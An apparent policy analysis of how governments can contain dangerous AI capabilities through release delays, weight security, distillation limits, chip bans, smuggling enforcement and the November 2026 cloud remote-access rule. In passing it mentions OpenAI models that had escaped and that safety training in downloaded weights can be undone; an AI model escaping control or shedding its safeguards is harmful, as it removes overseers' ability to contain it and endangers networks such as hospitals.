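Moonshot posted the weights on 27 July (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The American government had no good way to stop this in the four days after the assessment. It could have tried to put Moonshot on the Entity List, but that restricts what a company can buy and would not have prevented Moonshot from publishing the weights. It could also have asked Hugging Face, the American company that hosts most open models, to refuse the files. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page also links to ModelScope, a Chinese hosting service, so attackers could have downloaded the weights there.

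Two days before the launch, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) had proposed requiring American hosts to check that foreign open models pass safety tests before offering them. This would keep some dangerous models away from careless users. It would contain such models only if China adopted a similar system, which MacCarthy also hoped for. An outright ban on Chinese models would be expensive because American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash reportedly use them. Foreign attackers could also ignore the ban.

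Britain had even less power over Moonshot, but both governments could warn people. Four days is enough time to tell hospitals and water companies to install overdue security updates, though not enough for most of them to install them.

Only China could have stopped the release. Its main rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, would not have stopped it automatically because, as Hogue-Spears explains, they regulate services for the Chinese public, not models. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launching a service that could influence public opinion, but posting weights for foreigners to download doesn't count as offering a service to the public in China.

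China probably had the power to hold back K3 but chose not to use it. Its Export Control Law of 2020 lets the government impose temporary controls on technology that isn't yet on its lists, and officials can also tell a Chinese company to wait. In July the Ministry of Commerce had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. But open models have been China's most successful way of winning users abroad, and officials may not have thought it worth giving up that advantage to hold back a model that trails the American leaders at hacking.

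### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

A developer can delay a release without a government order. On 14 August Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying an open release, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

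The delay lasted two weeks. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring protect Z.ai's own service, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. The downloaded model keeps only the safety training, which users can often undo.

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. It scored 84.5 on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, slightly above Fable 5's 83.8, though Cornelißen notes that it was still worse than the best closed models at exploiting the flaws it found. Finding flaws was the main thing Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June. Eighty days after Fable 5's launch, anyone could download a model about as good at finding them.

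Supporters of open models point out that defenders use them too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's escaped models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos seems right about the first months after a release, when attackers need only one unrepaired flaw. Over several years, cheap tools for finding flaws may well help defenders more than attackers.

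### Theft

A capability can also spread when someone steals the weights. The thief gets the whole model at once and needs only enough hardware to run it.

Sharing weights with a small group is risky for the same reason. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Barnett accepts that authorities might stop a leak if only a few people have the weights, but doubts they could confirm that no other copies exist. The paper also cites research suggesting that thieves could compress the weights before transferring them, making the transfer shorter and harder to notice.

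An export control adds little to the law against theft, because someone stealing model weights won't apply for a license. Its main use is to make developers protect the weights better. Under 4E091, BIS could have refused a license to a company that wanted to store its best model in a poorly protected foreign data center. Since November 2026, a company has had to meet such security conditions only if BIS writes to it.

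Restricting a hosted model quickly can help, but once a thief has a model's weights, a restriction issued the next day is no better than one issued a year later. Security therefore has to be in place before anyone knows how dangerous the model will be, and ideally before its training ends.

### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights. It usually produces an imperfect copy. The laboratory needs its own chips for the training, so chip controls can slow distillation in a way they can't slow the theft of weights.

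On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. In Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

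China has a point about distillation, since AI companies commonly distill their own large models into smaller ones and the practice isn't illegal in itself. The American complaint is about distilling another company's model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using their models to build competitors, but violating those terms is a breach of contract, which is very different from breaking an export law.

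Kimi K3's results suggest that distillation transfers some abilities better than others. K3 came close to the leading models on general tests but was far behind at writing exploits, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain the gap. This is plausible because a laboratory distilling another model can copy only the answers the other model gives, and American developers block many requests for exploits. If this is right, safeguards on a closed model also slow the spread of its most dangerous abilities to open models.

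Restricting access should also slow distillation, but only if the restriction works. American companies already refuse to serve users in China, but MacCarthy reports that Chinese researchers and company experts reach the models through foreign intermediaries, and that Chinese authorities have tolerated this. A government order barring foreign users would face the same problem unless the developer checked who its customers really were. The order also couldn't recover answers that a laboratory had already collected.

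### How long a closed capability stays closed

Restricting a closed model can contain a capability only for about as long as an open model takes to match it. Researchers usually measure this lag by taking an open model's score and finding when a closed model first reached the same level.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures on general ability. The leading open model on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which equaled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI has tracked the average gap between open and closed models since January on its index, and Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that each can complete. UK AISI published its results on hacking in July. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's later estimate, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

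| Source | Ability | Open models compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, 93 days by 3 December |
| Epoch AI | General | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Best available by 1 September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
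| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The hacking figures are the relevant ones for a restriction like the June order, and by those figures a government has roughly half a year before an open model catches up. If Larkfield, the invented developer, had released its model on 1 March 2027, an open model might have matched it in September. The 38 days it took to cut off foreign access would have taken about a fifth of that time.

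That estimate could be wrong in either direction. UK AISI found a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by July, but Barry's later figure doesn't show further narrowing. The institute also warned that its results don't predict how soon open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. An overall score can also hide big differences between skills. GLM-5.3, for example, caught up at finding flaws but remained behind at exploiting them.

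The gap also leaves out unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A Chinese laboratory could have a model as good as Larkfield's in June and share it with the Chinese military months before the public could download one. If Beijing goes ahead with limits on open releases, the measured gap will grow and criminals will have to wait longer for good open models, but China's own hackers will not have to wait for a public release.

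Defenders can use the half year to repair what the restricted model can attack. UK AISI treats the gap mainly as time for this preparation. A restriction that keeps a hacking model from everyone, as the June order did for two weeks, uses up that time without letting defenders benefit.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried to restrict powerful software before. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, as a weapon that needed an export license. It did so because intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications.

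In June 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charges. By then MIT Press had printed PGP's code as a book, because export controls didn't apply to books. Volunteers abroad later scanned a printed edition and rebuilt the program from it.

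The controls worked better on companies. American firms such as Netscape sold foreigners a weakened version of their software, with 40-bit encryption keys. In 1995 a French student broke one of these keys in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors with stronger products.

In May 1999 a federal appeals court also ruled against the government, in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein. It held that encryption source code was protected speech and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The court later withdrew the ruling to hear the case again, but in January 2000 the government dropped most of the controls. Since then, people have been able to publish encryption code online if they notify the authorities.

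The controls therefore lasted more than eight years after PGP had made them largely ineffective against anyone willing to look for it. But they delayed strong encryption in ordinary products, which probably gave intelligence agencies several more years of easy access. Controls on AI will probably have a similar effect, limiting what large companies can sell to most users while the most determined users get what they want from published files.

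But weights are easier to control than encryption was, as long as nobody has released them. A good programmer could write an encryption program from a textbook, but recreating a leading model takes thousands of chips. Unlike PGP, Kimi K3 doesn't run on ordinary home computers. It also couldn't practically be smuggled out as a printed book, because at one character per byte and 3,000 characters per page, it would run to 520 million pages.

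The free speech argument is also weaker for weights than for source code. The judges in Bernstein's case reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. People can't read a model's weights that way, although a court might still protect weights for other reasons.

Encryption and model weights differ most in the effects of failed controls. After the government gave up, strong encryption made online shopping and banking safe, and the main harm was to police and intelligence agencies. Nearly everyone was better off because the controls had failed. Releasing a model that can break into hospital networks would also help some defenders, but there is no reason to expect it to turn out as well.

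## How long a chip ban takes to reduce computing power

A government that has lost control of a model's weights can still try to limit who has the chips to run it or train the next one, usually by banning sales. A sales ban only stops buyers from getting more chips. The chips they already have keep working, so the ban doesn't immediately reduce a laboratory's computing power.

A chip ban starts to limit a laboratory when its next training run needs more chips than it already has. The computation used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a laboratory with enough chips for a run twice as big as its last can keep up for about five months, and one with enough for a run five times as big for a year. Larkfield's invented rival ran short almost nine months after the rule took effect, which implies that it started with enough chips for a run about 3.3 times as big as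 its last.

### What each month of delay adds

A buyer can keep buying chips until a ban takes effect. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If a buyer's installed computing power grows at the same rate, a delay of *d* months leaves the buyer with 2^(d/9) times as much computing power as an immediate ban would have. A three-month delay leaves it with about 26% more.

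A buyer that expects the ban will probably buy chips faster. The last column of the table shows the results if the buyer purchases twice as many chips as usual during the delay.

| Delay before the ban | Extra computing power at the usual rate of buying | Extra computing power if the buyer doubles its purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8% | 16% |
| 3 months | 26% | 52% |
| 6 months | 59% | 117% |
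| 9 months | 100% | 200% |

Three months of doubled purchases gain the buyer almost as much as six months of ordinary ones.

In a hypothetical case, two laboratories each have 100,000 chips when a government decides to ban sales to one of them. The other keeps doubling its stock every nine months, so it has about 252,000 chips after one year, 635,000 after two and 1.6 million after three. The table shows the unrestricted laboratory's stock as a multiple of the restricted one's, by years since the decision.

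| When the ban takes effect | Chips the restricted laboratory ends up with | Rival's lead after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 100,000 | 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 16 times |
| After 3 months | 126,000 | 2.0 times | 5.0 times | 12.7 times |
| After 6 months | 159,000 | 1.6 times | 4.0 times | 10.1 times |
| After 6 months of doubled purchases | 217,000 | 1.2 times | 2.9 times | 7.4 times |

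The rival's lead grows in every case, but a six-month delay means it reaches any given size six months later, or about ten months later if purchases also double. Losing ten months is modest for a policy meant to last a decade, but officials worried about the next year would lose most of what they wanted, because the lead after twelve months would be only 1.2 times instead of 2.5 times.

### Changing the assumptions

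The nine-month figure is for worldwide sales, and a single buyer's stock may grow faster or slower. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's total AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a buyer's stock would grow 35% during a three-month delay and 82% during a six-month delay. Chinese buyers' stock has probably grown more slowly than the world's, since their share of the total has been falling. If it doubles every 18 months, it would grow 12% and 26% over the same delays.

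Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, so a Chinese company that tries to double its purchases next quarter may not find enough chips for sale. Rushing to buy more might mostly raise prices.

Leaks change the result much more. The calculation assumes that the ban stops every chip. If the restricted laboratory still gets a fifth of the chips it would otherwise have bought, from smugglers or domestic factories, its rival's lead is 1.9 times after one year, 3.1 after two and 4 after three, and it can never exceed five. In general, if a constant fraction *f* of the supply gets through, the lead levels off at 1/*f*. The lead can still grow very large if the leak is small, but a ban that leaks a lot stops getting more effective after a few years.

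The calculation also assumes that chips last forever. If a tenth of them failed each year, the restricted laboratory would have 73% of its original stock after three years, and its rival's lead would grow from 16 times to about 22 times. The difference is noticeable but comes far too late to help in an emergency. Large cloud companies write off their servers over about five or six years in their accounts, but they can replace old chips with ones that do more work for the same electricity. A company that can't buy replacements has good reason to keep its old chips running.

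Some Chinese companies seem to be doing so. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China*, CNBC reported in December 2026 that a Chinese satellite company had trained an image-analysis model on 16 Nvidia A800 chips. Nvidia hasn't sold the A800 since 2023, and it's unclear when the satellite company bought its chips.

Raw computing power understates what a buyer loses when it can't get new chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips account for much of the difference because they also have faster memory and better connections to each other. A laboratory limited to its old chips would therefore fall behind sooner in how many agents it can run than in how large a model it can train.

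### Buying ahead of a ban

Companies rush to buy chips before a ban, but it's hard to say how much of their buying is due to the expected ban. After the October 2022 rules, Nvidia designed slower versions of its best chips for China, the A800 and H800. Data Center Dynamics' *China's tech giants order $5bn in Nvidia chips* describes an August 2023 Financial Times report that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth because they feared Washington would ban these chips too. About $1 billion was for 100,000 A800s due in 2023, and the other $4 billion was for delivery in 2024.

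Nvidia replied in Yicai's *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says* that internet firms spend billions of dollars a year on data centers and often order many months ahead. This is a fair objection, since the report of the orders doesn't establish what the four companies would have ordered without the threat of a ban. That report also relied on unnamed people and counted orders rather than deliveries. BIS restricted both chips that October, so Nvidia could no longer deliver them in 2024 without a license. The 100,000 A800s due in 2023 had about as much computing power as 32,000 H100s.

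Chips that arrived before the ban remained useful for years. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and released it in December 2024, 14 months after BIS restricted the chip.

Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100 equivalents, between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the American restriction in April 2025. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter when the restriction arrived, and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth. The $7.1 billion total would have been well above the quarterly average, which suggests that buyers were speeding up their purchases. But DeepSeek's success that January had also raised Chinese companies' demand for chips to run models, so fear of a ban may explain only part of the increase.

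Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which is used in AI chips, in the months before the United States restricted it in December 2024. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and its production figures imply that Huawei had used nearly three-quarters of that share by the end of 2025. It expects the rest to run out in 2026. The stockpile therefore delayed much of the effect of the memory controls by one to two years.

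Chipmaking tools are another example. Japan and the Netherlands restricted advanced tools in the summer of 2023, months after reports that they had agreed with Washington to do so. ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print circuits onto chips, reported that China's share of its machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of that year to 46% in the third. These numbers are firmer than the A800 figure because they come from a company's account of what it sold. ASML said it was filling older orders, many for machines that make less advanced chips, so the increase wasn't all stockpiling.

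Stockpiled chipmaking tools weaken a control for longer than stockpiled memory does. Huawei uses up a memory stack each time it builds a chip, but a factory can use the same machine to make chips for many years.

### How much computing power China has

How soon a new ban would hurt China depends on how many chips it already has, which nobody knows exactly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) uses the main chip designers' sales to estimate that Chinese companies owned about one million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, just over 5% of the world's AI computing power. This estimate excludes smuggled chips, which *Diversion and resale* puts at another 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total. Adding them would bring the total to somewhat under two million.

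ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk writer estimated how much computing power China's AI services need and also got about 2.8 million. The two didn't share their numbers until both had finished, so the agreement is encouraging. But the second writer describes the second method as less precise and full of guesswork, and warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

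According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put China's share at 15%, but it covered only large systems that researchers could identify. According to the same paper, a system's location doesn't establish who uses it, because companies can rent many of these systems from abroad.

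OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly as much computing power as all the chips inside China had, including the smuggled ones. China has to divide its chips among dozens of companies and agencies, and many of the chips run existing services instead of training new models.

China still has enough computing power to repeat what others have already done. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the abandoned American control on model weights, would take 100,000 H100s about a month. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a single Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, which could in theory finish the same run in about 37 days.

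In practice it would probably take longer. The Horinger site uses Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

### Chinese-made chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia's total for 2026 is 5.9 million, about four times as many, and its chips are far more powerful. In H100 equivalents, Huawei's output for 2026 is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

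Huawei's main problem is currently memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 45,000 advanced silicon wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. In its baseline scenario, Huawei's Ascend processors need at most 20,000 a month. But the processors can't do the most demanding work without fast memory beside them, which Chinese factories have only begun to make. Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's expected 2026 production by the source of the memory.

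| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity | 750,000 |
| Foreign memory stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Foreign memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

More than a third of the chips depend on foreign memory, most of which Huawei can't easily replace. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory in 2028 as Chinese suppliers could provide, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

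These estimates depend heavily on how fast Chinese memory makers improve, and Epoch AI notes that Huawei compares better on memory speed, which matters a great deal for running models. Still, the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar conclusion, projecting that the computing power of Huawei's output will fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

China's total stock is nevertheless growing. If it had about two million H100 equivalents at the start of 2026, Huawei's production alone would increase that by more than 40% in a year. But Nvidia will make more computing power in 2026 than existed worldwide at the end of 2025. Without large imports, China's share of the world total would fall from about 10% to 6% or 7%.

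Large imports could quickly reverse the effect of a chip ban. CFR calculated that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China an amount of computing power that it could not produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The United States approved H200 sales to ten large Chinese companies in May 2026, according to Forkast, but the deals then stalled while the companies waited for permission from Beijing.

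### Smuggled chips

Smugglers usually buy chips through a company outside China and then ship them to China. Selling the chips isn't illegal there, so dealers can advertise openly. In 2024, reporters found dozens of these dealers online.

*Diversion and resale* estimates the total in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, discounts allegations that may be false or exaggerated, and scales up the result to account for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by how much each probably sells. The median estimates are 530,000 and 700,000 H100 equivalents respectively, and the combined estimate is 660,000.

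The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have found about a quarter of all smuggling, but allows for 10% to 80%. At the upper end of the range, most of China's computing power would have come from illegally imported chips. The estimate also depends heavily on whether the specific diversion allegations are right, and two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power in those allegations.

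The larger case involves Supermicro, an American server maker. Federal prosecutors have charged several of its employees with sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed most of it to China. According to the indictment, $510 million worth of servers went to China in the spring of 2025. The other case involves Megaspeed, the Singapore company that the US blacklisted in November 2026. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the gap doesn't prove that the missing chips reached China.

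Trade statistics provide some evidence of smuggling that doesn't depend on anonymous dealers or a prosecutor's case. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips, though customs data can contain ordinary errors.

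Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, abandoned the company's long-held position that nobody was diverting its best chips to China when he testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026), Huang now believes that people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, but doesn't believe that Megaspeed diverted them. He gave no quantity, so his testimony confirms that smuggling happens but doesn't narrow the estimates of how much.

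The hearing also showed how slowly companies and officials had reacted. Huang learned of the federal investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, report that Commerce officials asked for its sales records in May 2025. The blacklisting came 18 months after that request. It could stop Megaspeed from getting more chips, but it couldn't recover any that had already gone to China.

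A new ban can also make smuggling more profitable. While the H20 restriction was in force between April and July 2025, smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China, according to the Financial Times. Many were B200s, which are much more powerful than the H20. Some buyers who could no longer get the H20 legally apparently switched to more powerful smuggled chips.

### Whether slow controls are any use

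*Whack-a-Chip* (2024) argues that hardware controls are futile. It finds that Chinese companies were still using restricted chips and had trained excellent models on H20s, which were legal at the time. It argues that better software lets a laboratory get around any limit on chip performance.

The evidence is weaker than the conclusion. One example is Tencent's use of A100s in research, but Chinese companies could buy A100s legally until August 2022, so Tencent may have been using chips it bought before then. If so, the example is a reason to expect a delay while companies keep using the chips they already have, but it doesn't prove that the ban will never work. The H20 was legal because BIS had set its limits too high to cover it.

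Chinese models have become stronger evidence for the skeptics since then. Four years after the first chip rules, Kimi K3.1 Pro equaled one of Anthropic's leading models, which had come out about two months earlier. The controls haven't kept China's best laboratories years behind, whatever their effect on its computing power. Distillation probably helps explain this, as does a company's ability to concentrate its chips on one important model.

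People who defend the controls mostly point to what China can't manufacture. IFP, an American think tank, argues that Huawei and its competitors can't make AI chips at scale because the United States and its allies restricted chipmaking tools. Epoch AI agrees that the controls cause much of Huawei's disadvantage. SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch AI doubts that Chinese replacements will arrive before 2030. The 2026 memory shortage also comes from a rule BIS issued in 2024.

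This is the better argument, but it supports controls that governments imposed years before they needed them. It doesn't show that a ban imposed next month would help with a danger discovered this week. If officials had waited until 2026 to restrict memory and tools, Huawei could have spent the years before that buying both, and the new rule might not have limited its production until 2028. The older controls do help in an emergency, because a hostile laboratory starts with fewer chips and can't easily get more at home.

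### Which dangers a chip ban can affect

A chip ban can do little about a model that already exists. It would not have repaired Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026 or recalled Kimi K3's weights in July.

A ban can do somewhat more against a rival that has to train its own version of a dangerous model. The delay depends on how much computing power the rival lacks. A small shortage hardly matters, since a laboratory with half the chips it wants can often train for twice as long. A larger shortage matters more, but improvements in training methods gradually make up for it. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls at least threefold a year. At a threefold rate, a laboratory that needs *k* times the computing power it has must wait 12 × ln *k* / ln 3 months, which is about 15 months if it needs four times as much and 25 months if it needs ten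 times as much.

At the fastest rate among those estimates, sixtyfold a year, the same laboratories would wait only about four and seven months, respectively. The estimates vary so widely that officials can't reliably estimate how long a ban would delay a rival. They can be more confident that a ban won't delay a rival that already has enough chips. Several Chinese companies together probably have enough for a model that needs 100,000 H100s for a month.

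Chip bans are most useful when the warning concerns a model that nobody has trained yet. Suppose tests in March show that the best models can almost design a dangerous virus, and developers expect that going further will take much larger training runs, perhaps 18 months later. Assume also that a laboratory's stock of chips doubles every nine months unless it is restricted. If a government immediately bans chip sales to a rival, an unrestricted laboratory that started with the same number of chips will have four times as many as the rival after 18 months. If officials take six months to impose the ban and the rival doubles its purchases in the meantime, the unrestricted laboratory will have only 1.8 times as many.

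Barnett warns that states expecting a worldwide ban on advanced AI might stockpile chips beforehand so that they could keep developing it in secret. They could afford to buy chips much faster than a company could, and they might hide them in military data centers that no inspector could enter.

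## Rented computing power and chips already sold

A ban on sales leaves installed chips running, but a laboratory that rents its chips can lose access as soon as the owner closes its account, without anyone having to find or seize the hardware. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways of controlling AI hardware by how ready they are. Suspending a cloud customer is among those that governments could use now, because providers already do it routinely. A laboratory that downloads its finished model before the cutoff keeps the model and loses only future work.

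### What a provider has to know

A provider can act this quickly only if it already knows who the customer is, which company ultimately owns it and how much computing power it uses in total. Suppose the United States bars large rentals to Chinese companies, and a data center in Norway rents to Brightwater, a company registered in Singapore. Brightwater belongs to a laboratory in Hangzhou, but nothing on its account shows this. It may also have a second account through a reseller and a third with another provider.

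Total use is the easiest of these to establish within one company, because providers record which chips each customer rents and for how long for billing. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. Software can also distinguish AI training from other work by its use of power, memory and networks. It classified work correctly 95% of the time across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who are trying to disguise their work.

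Checking ownership takes longer, and no provider can see what a customer rents elsewhere. If one company refuses a customer, the customer can split its work among several others. A US executive order issued in October 2023 called for cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Anthropic had no nationality checks in June 2026, so it cut off everyone. A cloud company without ownership records for its customers would also be unable to cut off only the restricted ones. But its other customers may include banks and hospitals, so it would probably ask for more time rather than cut off everyone.

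### The November 2026 rule

The remote access rule, which BIS published on 19 November 2026, makes these checks a condition of getting American chips. It is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad what they can't buy. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center gives or will give certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

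Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. Exceeding the threshold takes 758 H100s, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s, according to National Law Review. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import more than twice that much computing power each year without a license.

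The rule adds up the chips at linked data centers, meaning sites that share work over a network and operate as one, so a provider can't avoid the threshold by splitting a tenant's chips among several buildings. It's less clear how the rule applies when a laboratory rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies. If the laboratory uses them all to train one model, BIS might consider the sites linked, but no supplier could easily find out that its chips were part of a larger group.

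Law firms also interpret the threshold differently. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) applies it to each customer, while WilmerHale seems to apply it to the total a data center provides to all companies from the restricted countries. If the Norwegian data center rents 600 H100s to Brightwater and 200 to an unrelated Chinese game studio, it needs a license under WilmerHale's reading but not under Katten's.

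Suppliers can't protect themselves by not asking questions, because "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). BIS expects suppliers to obtain records of how a data center screens its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier resolves the problem before shipping. The rule also covers more than the direct customer, so chips that a Norwegian firm rents to train a model for a Chinese company count toward the threshold.

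The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a data center bought 5,000 H100s for Norwegian customers and later rents 1,000 of them to Brightwater, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a license, even though no chip has moved. Suppliers that ship chips without a license have to warn buyers in writing about this requirement.

BIS also requires a license for advanced chips sent for any use to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent company are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

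| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | New shipments and new rentals covered by the rule need a license |
| 19 December 2026 | Shipments already under way must have arrived |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centers that were already serving restricted tenants above the threshold need a license to continue |

A data center has to hold the license, not just have applied for it, by 17 February. BIS took an average of 62 days to process a license application in 2025. At that speed, an operator that applies after 17 December will probably have to disconnect its tenant and wait. BIS will judge each application individually, so nobody can yet say how many tenants will lose access.

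Some data centers may not have 90 days, because BIS now says that its October 2023 chip rule already required a license when a Chinese company used more than half of a data center's computing power. BIS urges violators to report themselves. Nvidia told data centers earlier in November that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, which would keep them under that threshold, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*.

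The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States. National Law Review explains that the chips in them have not been exported, so the rule does not apply to a Chinese company renting in Virginia. The exception is large because most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, although American providers are also the easiest for Washington to watch.

### What 90 days are worth to a tenant

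A tenant with 750 H100s is just below the threshold. Training runs often use about 40% of a chip's top speed, and there are 7,776,000 seconds in 90 days, so in that time the tenant can perform

750 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

At that rate, it would take 10.7 years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the abandoned control on model weights. The table shows the same calculation for larger tenants.

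| H100s rented | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 10.7 years |
| 5,000 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.6 years |
| 32,500 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 90 days |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 29 days |

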